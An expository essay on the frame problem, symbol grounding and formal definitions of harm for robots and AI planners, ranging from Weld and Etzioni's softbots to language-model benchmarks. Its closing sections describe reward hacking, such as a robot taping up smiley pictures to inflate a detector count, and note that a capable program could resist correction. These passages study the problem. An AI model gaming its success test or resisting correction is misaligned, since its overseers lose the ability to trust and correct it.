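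The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. It has just proved that removing the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how often the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The next model, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

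R1 made the same mistake as the hospital robot did with the lift, and nothing in the story suggests that R1's symbol for the bomb referred to anything but the bomb. A goal like "no human is harmed" makes the problem worse than it was for R1. A planner that has to get a cart to the ward can stop once it finds one way that works. To establish that nobody gets hurt, it has to rule out every way in which somebody might be, so it has no obvious place to stop looking.

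Dennett thought philosophers had missed this difficulty because people deal with it so easily. Making a midnight snack takes an enormous amount of knowledge that nobody notices using, for example that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle. Few of these facts follow from one another, so a small set of axioms won't generate them. A system that stores them all must find the relevant ones within seconds.

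### Fodor on relevance

Fodor argued that telling the robot to consider only what is relevant to its action restates the problem, because anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else. Whether calling the lift is dangerous depends on the maintenance log and the operating schedule, but on another day it might depend on a power cut or the weight of a new scanner. The robot may have all these facts in its memory with nothing to mark them as relevant to the lift. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

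Fast search is only a partial answer. A search engine can take a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody has to think of searching for them together. A programmer could write rules for what is relevant in each context. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that the program would then need to recognise the context, which requires judging what is relevant in a wider context, and so on. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, accordingly defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a system can, without magic, be sensitive to relevance that changes with context.

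Fodor also attacked the assumption that most things stay the same when somebody acts. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge changes every particle in the universe from a fridgeon to a non-fridgeon. A logician can represent this change in one line, so it causes no computational trouble. But Fodor argued that "most things don't change" is true only for a sensible choice of predicates, and it is hard to say what makes a choice sensible.

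HARMED is a less contrived predicate than "fridgeon", but it too can become true of something that nothing has touched. If harm means being worse off than one would otherwise have been, a robot that locks the pharmacy at midnight may harm everyone who turns out to need a drug before morning, even though they may be asleep in other buildings. A robot can reasonably assume that a chair keeps its colour unless there is a special reason for it to change. If it makes the same assumption about HARMED, it will miss many of the cases its programmer was worried about.

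McDermott replied that people don't solve the general problem either. They often fail to foresee the consequences of their actions even when they have all the information they need, for example when they are learning chess. Fodor answered that human fallibility doesn't explain how people decide what to consider and what to ignore, which they usually do well.

Fodor is right that a theory of the mind has to explain this, but the hospital doesn't need a theory. It already employs nurses who sometimes call a lift that somebody else needs more urgently, so a robot that overlooked about as much as a nurse does would be good enough. McDermott's reply lowers the standard to one an engineer might reach, though it doesn't show that hand-written rules can reach it. R1 made a mistake that even a tired nurse wouldn't make. The reply is also less reassuring about a machine that can do things no nurse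 has done, because nobody has learned what to watch for.

### A correct rule and a lying operator

Briggs (2012), in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, imagined a robot in a room with several towers of soda cans. The robot has one trivially easy ethical rule, which is never to knock down a tower that doesn't belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to somebody else.

The robot refuses the order to knock down the red tower of cans. The operator then turns it to face the tower and tells it to go straight ahead. It drives through the cans because it has no rule connecting "go straight" with the destruction of a tower. A programmer can add one, but must then deal with a tower hidden behind another, or one that topples into its neighbour. Each new ability, such as throwing things or repainting towers, gives a malicious operator more cases to exploit.

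Briggs then supposed that the programmer had fixed all this. The operator tells the improved robot that its sensor is faulty and that the tower in front of it is really green. The robot believes this and destroys the tower. Its successor trusts its own sensors over the operator's word, so the operator announces that the owner has just given the red tower away. No sensor can detect ownership, so the robot destroys the tower again. Once an operator gives a forbidden order, the final version stops believing anything that operator says. It can't be fooled, but it is useless to honest people who forget which tower is which, because it won't listen to their explanations.

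When the robot drives straight into the tower, it has failed, like R1, to infer a consequence. The lies work differently, because the operator can deceive the robot only if its words are attached to the world well enough for the lie to have the intended effect. A robot that couldn't connect "green" with green things would have had no reason to change its mind when the operator used the word. Someone who wanted the hospital robot to use the corridor could likewise tell it that the figure on the floor was the nursing school's mannequin. The cart would then run over Ben even if there were nothing wrong with the goal formula, the reference of its terms or the way the robot made predictions.

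### Whether grounding would solve both problems

So far the grounding problem has concerned what HARMED refers to, and the frame problem has concerned how to apply it to an action's results. Harnad (1993), in *Problems, Problems*, linked the two much more closely, describing the frame problem as a symptom of ungrounded symbols. When a small program makes a few sensible inferences, people assume that it understands the situation. Then it does something bizarre, such as behaving as if everything in a room ceased to exist when somebody left. On Harnad's view, this behaviour shows that the program never had that understanding. He argued that adding more sentences to the program postpones the next surprise, and that the cure is to ground the symbols in a robot's abilities.

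The diagnosis fits R1 well. Its designers wrote WAGON, and readers of the story expect a wagon to carry its load. If the designers had called the wagon G201 and its load G202, nobody would have expected the program to infer where G202 would end up.

Whether grounding solves the frame problem depends on how much grounding includes. If it means only a reliable connection between symbols and the things they stand for, each problem can occur without the other. R1 could have perfect detectors for wagons, batteries and bombs and still pull the bomb out of the room. A planner with Reiter's axioms and renamed symbols handles persistence well in a small, closed domain, although none of its symbols is grounded by Harnad's standard.

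Harnad had a more demanding idea of grounding, which requires a system to deal with things as well as people do. Such a system would surely know that a bomb on a wagon moves with the wagon, since people know this. But this makes solving the frame problem part of the definition of "grounded", and it doesn't help an engineer work out which part of the system would solve it. Harnad's account more usefully suggests that a system might learn to recognise things and to predict what happens to them from the same experience. A robot that has pulled many wagons could learn to recognise them and also learn that their loads move with them.

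In 2013, a participant in the online debate about Friendly AI argued for a related connection, using the Yale shooting problem. The participant kept the formulas but changed ALIVE to HAPPY and LOADED to SURPRISED, to tell a story about someone who hates surprises. She starts out happy, somebody surprises her on day 1, and a surprise on day 2 would make her unhappy on day 3. Nothing in the symbols distinguishes this story from the original, but readers draw opposite conclusions. A loaded gun stays loaded, so the victim dies, whereas a surprise is over by the next day, so she is fine.

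This is McDermott's renaming test applied to change over time, and it correctly shows that Reiter's solution depends on what the axiom writer knows. Whoever writes the axiom for LOADED has to know that guns don't unload themselves, and knows this from the symbol's intended meaning. The participant inferred that a machine that also understood the symbols could work out such conditions for itself. This is plausible if understanding includes knowing how guns behave. But a detector for loaded guns reports only whether a gun is loaded now. The machine could use it to learn how waiting affects guns by checking many of them before and after a wait, but until it does, it is no better off than a machine with only the axioms.

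The participant also argued in reverse that, since extra axioms can rule out readings, as Hayes had hoped, some grounding and a large stock of axioms, such as Cyc's, might leave few possible readings of "Bill Clinton was stuck up a tree". The participant doubted that this would work, and asked whether it would ever do the same for "this human is enjoying a worthwhile life". The doubt is reasonable, because cameras can help to fix what "tree" applies to and nearly everyone accepts the same axioms about trees, but cameras can't help to fix what counts as a worthwhile life, and people don't agree on the axioms for one.

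### Language models and the car wash

Language models get their knowledge of consequences from text, so nobody has to write axioms for it. But with them the logical frame problem has returned in a form that STRIPS never had. *ProRAC* (2025) describes how models tracking objects through a series of actions sometimes change an object's state after an unrelated action, or fail to change it when they should. The models also overlook indirect effects, which *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) tests in chains up to four steps long.

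*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested the epistemological problem by asking models to guide a visitor to a library. The prompt contained ten facts about the city, including a building close to collapse and mimosas in flower, and the models had to decide which mattered. OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 53.6 points out of 60, while several small models scored close to zero. This is weak evidence that any model has solved the problem, because there was only one scenario and the grader, GPT-4o, was also one of the models tested. More importantly, somebody had already narrowed everything the models knew to ten facts, and Fodor's question was how a mind does that narrowing.

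A question that spread on social media in February 2026 is a better test because it leaves out the fact that matters. It asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) presents this as a modern frame problem because the question never mentions where the car is. In that study, a prompt that made the model reason in a fixed structure raised its success rate from 0 to 85 per cent. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the same method succeeded every time in a ten-line prompt but at most 30 per cent of the time in a 60-line prompt of the sort companies use in their products.

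In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions with similar traps, such as plans for carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that invite calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 per cent of the time. The researchers selected questions that a strong model had failed, so this figure doesn't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use, and newer models may do better. Like R1, the models often had the information they needed but didn't use it. They often produced the missing fact when the researchers asked about it without the distracting task, and some even pointed out the problem and then went ahead with the plan.

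These results count against treating the frame problem as merely a symptom of poor grounding. The structured prompt improved the answers by changing how the model used what it already had. It gave the model no cameras and none of the direct experience of cars or car washes that Harnad could say a model trained on text lacks.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Model Says Walk* that even a correct answer can be misleading. A model may recommend driving because it has taken into account that the car is needed at the destination, or because it tends to recommend driving. To tell these cases apart, they wrote pairs of questions in which a small change removes the hidden condition, such as replacing a couch with a lamp that a person could carry. They then measured how much more often a model chose the more demanding option when the condition applied than when it didn't. Human raters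 scored 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the condition made no difference. Nine of the ten models scored lower, and the weakest scored 0.41.

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, so it would get full marks on an ordinary test. But it also chose the more demanding option in 18 per cent of the trials where nothing required it. A hospital that tested its robot only with patients lying in the corridor wouldn't notice this error. The robot would avoid every patient, but would also take the long way round with an urgent dose of insulin when the corridor was empty.

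## Programs that were given a definition of "harm"

Several researchers have written a ban on harm into a working program or a mathematical theory. Each time, somebody had to decide what "human" and "harm" would apply to. This section covers who decided and how well their choices held up.

The best-known ban on harm is Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, from the 1942 story "Runaround". It forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Asimov wrote it in plain English, as people now do for robots that run on language models. Most of the stories are about conflicts between the laws, but in a few the problem is how robots interpret the word "human". In *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots on the planet Solaria count only people who speak with a Solarian accent as human, so they attack visitors without breaking the First Law. In "That Thou Art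 Mindful of Him" (1974), a manufacturer asks two robots to work out which people they should obey. The robots decide that appearance and ancestry are irrelevant and conclude that they themselves are the best human beings available.

The Solarian mistake has a real counterpart. *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, from the rescue robotics centre CRASAR, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it avoided people. The robot actually avoided sources of heat, so it would also steer round a radiator and might not steer round a patient under a thick blanket.

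### A planner that protects files

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a planner could obey Asimov's law. Their main examples are softbots, programs that carry out a user's orders by running commands on a computer. In one example, a user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It succeeds by deleting scientific papers' source files, which nobody had backed up.

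Weld and Etzioni considered giving the planner a score for every state of the world, but the planner might then have to examine every plan to find the best one. They also considered making it prove that each action was harmless before taking it, but rejected this as computationally intractable. They settled on two simple kinds of condition that an ordinary planner could check while planning.

The stronger kind is *dont-disturb*. If *C* is a sentence, dont-disturb(*C*) means that no action in the plan may make *C* false. To protect files, the user writes

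dont-disturb(WRITTEN-TO-TAPE(f) or ISA(f, FILE)),

where *f* stands for any file. The sentence inside the brackets is true of a file as long as the file exists, and it stays true after a deletion if there is a copy on tape. It becomes false only when both the file and the copy are missing.

More exactly, let *W*₀ be the state of the world at the start and *W*ⱼ the state after the *j*th action. Every instance of *C* that is true in *W*₀ must also be true in each *W*ⱼ. The condition therefore forbids only new violations. If *C* requires all of a user's files to be private and one is already public, the softbot doesn't have to make that file private. A practical advantage is that a softbot can always satisfy any set of these conditions by doing nothing.

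Whenever the planner considers adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each condition and works out when the two would conflict. For the deletion of a file called paper.tex, the comparison looks like this:

```
Condition:       WRITTEN-TO-TAPE(f) or ISA(f, FILE)
Action:          DELETE(PAPER.TEX)
Effect:          not ISA(PAPER.TEX, FILE)
They conflict if: not WRITTEN-TO-TAPE(PAPER.TEX)
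```

The planner then has four possible responses.

1. *Disavow*: if the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage and the planner can add it. This doesn't apply here, because paper.tex exists.
2. *Confront*: if the effect happens only in certain circumstances, the planner can make sure that those circumstances don't arise. This doesn't apply either, because the deletion command always deletes.
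3. *Evade*: the planner can add a step that keeps the whole sentence true. Here it can copy paper.tex to tape.
4. *Refuse*: the planner can drop the action and look for another way to free some space.

So the softbot either backs up the paper or leaves it alone. If it can't find any safe plan, it disobeys the user, because dont-disturb conditions take priority over orders.

The weaker kind of condition, *restore*, allows an action to make *C* false as long as *C* is true again by the end of the plan. For example, a softbot that uncompresses old mail to search it should compress it again afterwards. Orders take priority over restore conditions, so the planner first finds a way to carry out the order, then adds clean-up steps, giving up on any it can't achieve.

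The difference between the two would matter a great deal in the hospital. With an action that treats injuries, the original robot could run Anna over and then treat her, because its goal concerned only the end of the plan. A restore condition would still allow this. The condition

dont-disturb(not HUMAN(x) or not HARMED(x))

would not, because the sentence becomes false as soon as the cart hits her. Weld and Etzioni had found a cheap way to close a serious loophole in the goal language. But the condition does nothing for Ben. The list has no entry HUMAN(BEN), so "not HUMAN(BEN)" counts as true and the planner finds no conflict.

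### Who decided what counted as harm

Neither dont-disturb nor restore refers to harm. Weld and Etzioni wanted conditions that would work in any domain, so they left the user to write the expression in brackets after each one. They objected to the main alternative, engineering an agent's reactions by hand, partly because people have different notions of harm and somebody would have to rebuild the agent for each of them.

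This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves the hard part to the user. Somebody who has protected files from deletion may not think of a command that empties a file. After this command runs, paper.tex still exists, the disk has more free space, and the condition is satisfied, but its text is gone. A tape that holds last month's draft also satisfies WRITTEN-TO-TAPE, although the user has lost a month's work.

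The symbol FILE is easy to connect to files because the operating system keeps the official record of which files exist, and a softbot can consult it at any time. A hospital has no such record of who has come to harm. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the planner starts with complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world while it works, and that every action description lists all of the action's effects. The last assumption avoids the ramification problem, the problem of working out an action's indirect effects. These assumptions are nearly true of a computer with little other activity. Weld and Etzioni end their paper by asking how to do without the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

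Weld and Etzioni did little with the other half of Asimov's law, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm. They suggested adding a name to each condition, so that a softbot could guard against violations by a user called Sam as well as its own. But the softbot wouldn't know what Sam was trying to do, and might tidy away things that Sam was still using. It might also refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for danger. They expected users to find such a softbot extremely annoying.

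### A robot and a hole in the floor

Twenty years later, Winfield, Blum and Liu, a team in Bristol and Berlin, built a robot that could act on the second half of the law. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) describes their experiment with small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, where a 60-centimetre square of floor counted as a dangerous hole. One robot, which they called A after Asimov, had to cross the arena without entering the square. Another robot, H, stood in for a human. H could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, and drove straight towards it.

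Robot A chose its movements using a simulator that ran on a nearby laptop. Twice a second, the simulator tried up to about 30 possible movements and predicted where both robots would be over the next ten seconds. The program then gave each outcome a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. Winfield and his colleagues illustrate the scores with a simplified choice between four movements.

| What A does | Danger to A | Danger to the human |
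|---|---|---|
| Turns left, away from the hole | 0 | 10 |
| Goes straight on | 10 | 10 |
| Turns right, towards the human | 4 | 4 |
| Stands still | 0 | 10 |

The program applies a short rule to these scores. If the human is equally safe whatever A does, A picks a movement that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the movement least dangerous to the human. In this case, A turns right and risks a slow collision (scored 4) to prevent a fall (scored 10).

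Robot A avoided the hole every time it crossed the arena alone. When the team added H, A left its path, headed H off and then continued to its destination. It succeeded in every run, though the team didn't report the number of runs.

They then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A saved one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. In a blog post, Winfield (2014) explains that A usually had time to save one. In the runs where it saved neither, it had started towards one robot, detected the danger to the other, changed direction and arrived too late for both. The team deliberately gave A no rule for choosing between them, partly because Winfield thought ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule.

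These 14 failures happened because Robot A's program made a fresh decision every half-second, with nothing to keep it to the previous one. The reference of the goal terms was not the problem, since the robot had the correct position of the hole and of both stand-ins throughout. A rule that made it finish one rescue before starting another would probably have prevented most of the failures, whether or not that rule was morally right.

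The terms worked well because the researchers had supplied their reference by hand. Winfield says they just told A where the hole was, so "harm" applied to a set of coordinates where nothing bad could happen to anybody. An overhead tracking system located the robots by reflective markers on their hats and passed on their positions, so "human" applied to whatever the team had registered as H or H2. A person in the arena without a hat would have been, at most, an obstacle.

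The experiment improved on the hospital planner in one important way, because nobody wrote an action description stating that turning right would save H. The program worked out the effect of an interception from the simulator's model of how H moved and avoided obstacles. But it could predict only what the team had built into it, and Winfield and colleagues note that A couldn't respond to changes in its surroundings. They did not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project, by Anderson and Anderson, that had put even limited moral principles into a real robot.

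### Harm as a comparison

Falling into a hole is easy to program as a harm because a simulator can detect it from the robot's position. In a hospital, judging harm often requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. In 2022, two groups of researchers defined this comparison mathematically.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from three things that the user of their definition must provide. A causal model describes what each action would lead to. A utility function *U* scores the outcomes from the affected person's point of view. A default action provides the comparison, which in medicine might be giving no treatment. Suppose that somebody takes an action and the outcome is *y*. The harm is then

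Σ Pr(*y*\*) × max(0, *U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *y*\* of the default action, and Pr(*y*\*) is the probability, given everything that did happen, that the default action would have led to *y*\*. In words, the harm is how much better off the person would have been on average, counting only the cases in which they would have been better off. The other cases count as benefit, which the definition measures separately.

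Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 patients out of 100 and has no effect on the other 40, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20 through an allergic reaction. With either treatment, 80 out of 100 patients survive, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

The definition of harm explains this preference, which a utility function that scores only survival can't do. Nobody who dies after Treatment 1 would have lived without it, so its harm is zero. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in 100. If the allergy is equally common among patients who would have recovered untreated and those who wouldn't, then 10 of those 20 would have lived without treatment, so the harm is 10 patients in 100.

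The harm figure in that calculation depends on what the modeller assumes about the causes. A clinical trial can't show how many of the 20 would have recovered by themselves, because no patient both takes the treatment and goes without it. The harm would be 20 in 100 if the allergy occurred only in people who would have recovered anyway, and zero if it never occurred in them. A trial would show 80 per cent survival regardless.

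An objective is *factual* if it scores what happens and ignores why. Richens and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that for any factual objective there is some change in circumstances after which a machine that maximises it will choose needlessly harmful actions, even if it can retrain. They propose subtracting from the utility a penalty equal to the expected harm times λ, a number that represents how much the user wants to avoid causing harm.

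They tried this on a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Compared with the dose that had the best average effect, a somewhat lower dose cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and gave up only 2 per cent of the benefit. But the outcome is a score for psychiatric symptoms, so a patient counts as harmed only if they improve less than they would have without the drug. Weight gain doesn't count, however severe, because the symptom scale doesn't measure it.

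### Harm as causing a bad outcome

The rival definition comes from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. It replaces the default action with a *default utility*, roughly the level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect in the circumstances. An action harms somebody if two things are true:

1. the person ends up below the default utility;
2. the action, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome, as opposed to a better one.

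The default utility separates harming people from failing to benefit them. A diner who leaves no tip makes the waiter worse off than if the diner had tipped. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, this plausibly harms the waiter, while in much of Europe it doesn't. The diner's action and its result are the same in both places, so the difference must come from what the waiter could expect.

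The word "caused" needs care too. The obvious test, whether the outcome would have been different without the action, fails when another cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose a patient who would have died of the disease on Thursday takes Treatment 2 and dies of the allergy on Tuesday. She would have died without the treatment as well, yet the treatment killed her. Beckers and his colleagues use a definition of causation by Halpern that lets an analyst hold some of the actual facts fixed while changing the action. If we hold fixed the fact that the disease didn't kill her and take away the treatment, she lives, so the treatment caused her death.

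In a second paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they apply their definition to the same two treatments. They set the default utility to the utility of being cured, reasoning that treatments that good exist, and they compare each treatment with every other option, not just with no treatment. Their results for both treatments differ from those of Richens and his colleagues.

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
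|---|---|---|
| Die | 20 | 20 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated (harm for Richens and colleagues) | 0 | 10 |
| Die, but would have lived under at least one other option | 16 | 16 |
| Die because of the treatment chosen (harm for Beckers and colleagues) | 16 | 20 |

Of the 20 patients who die after Treatment 1, 16 would have survived Treatment 2. Of the 20 who die after Treatment 2, 10 would have lived untreated and another 6 would have been saved by Treatment 1. The remaining 4 patients die whatever the doctor does, and they account for the whole difference between 16 and 20. They die of the disease if they get Treatment 1 and of the treatment itself if they get Treatment 2.

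Treatment 2 is more harmful under both definitions, which matches the doctors' judgment. But a robot with a strict rule against causing harm could give Treatment 1 under only one of them.

Beckers and colleagues think that taking "no treatment" as the default is a serious mistake, because a hospital that treated nobody would then count as harming nobody. This could matter a lot when the penalty λ is large. Suppose that Treatment 2 is the only one in stock, and that survival counts as 1 and death as 0. Treating a patient then scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, while leaving the patient alone scores 0.5. For any λ above 3, the robot withholds the treatment, and 50 patients in 100 die instead of 20. Richens and his colleagues used values of 10 and 100 in their drug example. Their formula doesn't require such a large value here, but a cautious hospital might well choose one without realising the consequences.

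### Cases that divide the two definitions

Each group offers an example meant to show a flaw in the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient, causing a very rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. But if the default action is to follow the standard guidelines, the doctor took the default action, so comparing the two gives a harm of zero.

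Richens and colleagues answer that a default action is only a baseline and doesn't have to be what a good doctor would do. Finding out whether the medicine harmed the patient means comparing it with no medicine, and that comparison gives a harm greater than zero.

Their own example concerns a drowning soldier. An officer on the bank has a duty to rescue him if possible. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Richens and his colleagues conclude that the officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died either way. On the rival definition, an analyst may hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer's decision caused the death and harmed the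 soldier.

This verdict on the officer seems wrong, and it is a more serious problem than the allergic reaction, because the definition itself allows the analyst to hold that fact fixed. But Richens and his colleagues also have to deal with second causes. If one thief robs a man moments before another would have, the robbery counts as harmless under their basic formula. They get the right answer by counting only the effects that travel along certain causal paths, which the analyst chooses.

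A judgment about harm can depend on which options the analyst includes in the model, as an example about a self-driving car shows. The car detects a stationary vehicle ahead eight seconds before it would crash. Its rules allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting him. Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in the crash. The manufacturer's model contains two options, the fence and the crash, so the manufacturer can argue that the car harmed Bob only to prevent something worse. Bob's model adds a third option, in which the car alerts him and he swerves to safety, and under this model the manufacturer's argument fails. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute. They say their definition is meant to show exactly what the two sides disagree about.

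This improves on the vague phrase "worse off than otherwise". A hospital committee could usefully discuss a scale of well-being, a default and a list of options, which it could not do with the word "harm" alone. But the committee, or a modeller working for it, would have to supply all three. In the medical example, the model has a variable that equals 1 when the patient survives. Neither definition connects this variable to an actual patient, so a planner that used it would still need some way to find out Ben's condition.

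### Proving that a robot does no harm

The idea of proving that actions are harmless before taking them, which Weld and Etzioni rejected as intractable, has become popular again. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of such proposals with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. If the specification rules out harm to people, the world model has to define "harm" and "people" as predicates, like HARMED and HUMAN in the hospital planner.

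Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied formal verification to decision-making programs like the one in the example of the robot and the hole. They could check that such a program chooses the option its own rule ranks as most ethical, which a programming error could prevent. But the check takes the predicted outcomes and their danger scores as given, so the program would still pass if somebody had typed in the wrong coordinates for the hole.

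Until recently, writing proofs took so much labour that this alone was reason to doubt anyone could verify a large system. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years. Language models can now write some machine-checkable proofs about software, which reduces this labour. Suppose one of them proves that a certain program can't crash with a memory error, whatever input it receives.

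A memory error happens when a program tries to use memory it isn't allowed to use. The formal rules of the programming language and the chip determine which memory that is, so a proof checker can check for these errors without information from outside the computer. Nobody has written comparable rules for harm, so a proof checker can't yet check for it in the same way.

Even here, the hardware may not behave as the proof assumes. In an attack known as Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip over and over until the electrical disturbance changes data in neighboring rows. The program can obey every formal rule while this happens. Engineers treat it as a defect in the chip, and manufacturers try to build chips that behave as the rules require. But if a patient comes to harm in a way that the definition of HARMED leaves out, the definition is wrong, and only the definition can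 be changed.

Making proofs easier to produce therefore removes one obstacle but not the other, since no proof about the hospital planner's list can protect Ben while he is missing from it.

A more promising approach is to leave "harm" out of the specification and prove something narrower. Suppose the cart travels at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows by 1 metre per second every second. It covers 0.2 metres before the brakes act and another 0.5 metres while braking. If its range sensor detects every object within 1 metre, an engineer can prove that the cart will stop before it reaches anything in its path. The proof relies on assumptions about the sensor, the brakes and the floor, all of which engineers know how to test. This guarantee would protect Ben even though he is on nobody's list, because it applies to any object on the floor, but it would not help a patient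 upstairs whose insulin is two hours late.

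## Why Friendly AI writers expected definitions and examples to miss the target

An engineer can prove that a cart will stop in time because a slow cart can hurt people in only a few ways. Yudkowsky and other Friendly AI writers had in mind machines far more capable than people, whose actions nobody could list in advance. They expected such a machine to go wrong even if its makers defined its goal terms with great care, or taught it the terms with well-chosen examples. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

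1. A goal-seeking program pursues whatever its test for success accepts.
2. People set the test with a finite definition or a finite number of examples.
3. Many different categories fit the same definition or the same examples.
4. A powerful program will meet, or create, cases that its makers never considered.
5. It may therefore satisfy the test without doing what its makers intended.

The *test* is the part of the goal system that determines whether a situation counts as success. In the hospital planner, it is the routine that checks the goal formula against the list of facts.

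Ben got hurt because the planner's test accepted a route that its programmer would have rejected. Any software can have this kind of fault, but the Friendly AI writers worried more about it in capable programs, because they search for ways to pass their tests.

Suppose a hospital wants cheerful patients, so it gives a robot the goal of making a detector count as many smiling faces as possible. Normally, one in a thousand of the detector's hits is a mistake, usually a photograph on a bedside table. The robot can cheer up a patient in 20 minutes, or it can print a picture of a smiling face and tape it to the wall in 10 seconds. In an eight-hour shift, it can cheer up 24 patients or put up 2,880 pictures. A robot that maximises the count prints pictures, and now every hit is a mistake. The detector works as well as it did before, but the hospital had measured its accuracy on faces that the robot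 didn't choose.

An ordinary bug does nothing until somebody happens to trigger it, but a program that looks for the easiest way to pass a test tends to find the faults that make passing easy. Researchers now call this *reward hacking* when it happens in reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards and penalties. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes it as exploiting loopholes to maximise reward without achieving the intended goal.

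The fault is also hard to notice early. Before the robot has a printer, it can raise the count only by pleasing patients, so its trials go perfectly. By the time the fault appears, the programmers may be unable to fix it, because a sufficiently capable program could resist correction.

### Where a definition has to end

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so the programmer has to define it. A philosopher's paraphrase in terms of human nature and its potential won't do, because the language has no terms for those either. The programmer has to keep defining terms until the definition uses only primitives the language supplies, such as mathematical operations and memory addresses.

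Bostrom's point is true, but it is less of an obstacle than it sounds. No programming language has a built-in term for checkmate, yet programmers defined it long ago. A trained network can recognise a cat through a great many multiplications and additions, none of which anybody wrote as part of a definition of "cat". His point is a strong objection to defining "happiness" in a few lines of code, but a much weaker one to having a system learn it from examples. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) rejected Bostrom's broader view that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to implement.

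Defining a term down to primitives isn't enough to make it refer to the right things either. In the hospital planner, HUMAN(x) counts as true when a certain string is stored in memory, so its definition already ends where Bostrom requires, but Ben was still left out. Eleven years before Bostrom, Yudkowsky (2003) set a more demanding standard in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He wrote that a finished theory of Friendly AI would have to be stated entirely in terms of things that physically exist outside the machine, the sensory information that reaches it, and the computations it can perform. He admitted he didn't have such a theory.

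*The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* gives a reason to expect trouble with definitions in particular. Birds resemble one another in many ways at once, and any simple rule for picking them out will probably have exceptions. "Feathered flying thing" leaves out penguins and lets in arrows. The essay adds that complaining about such exceptions can be nitpicking, because the phrase only has to direct a listener's attention to the right group. That works for listeners who have already seen birds, but a program that had only the phrase and the goal of producing as many birds as possible might well make arrows instead.

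### Hibbard's alternative

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also distrusted written rules. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he rejected Asimov's laws because laws are always ambiguous and need judges to apply them. He worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes in the laws that governed its own behaviour.

He proposed to give machines something like love for all humans, in two steps. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines, which would be rewarded when people were happy and penalised when they were unhappy. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as rewards.

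Hibbard saw some of the dangers and warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother who values each of her children and gives most of her energy to the one who needs it.

Yudkowsky objected that the learned idea of happiness might fit things that aren't happy, or aren't even people. An early version of the objection appears in Hibbard's reply of May 2003, which quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine. The following year, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave two examples of what he called "the hard part" of Friendly AI, which was to design a framework for a lasting goal that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity:

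- People press a reward button whenever the machine pleases them. The machine goes on to fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers that represent its total reward.
- People train the machine on the problem of making humans smile. It ends up with a goal that it can satisfy by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

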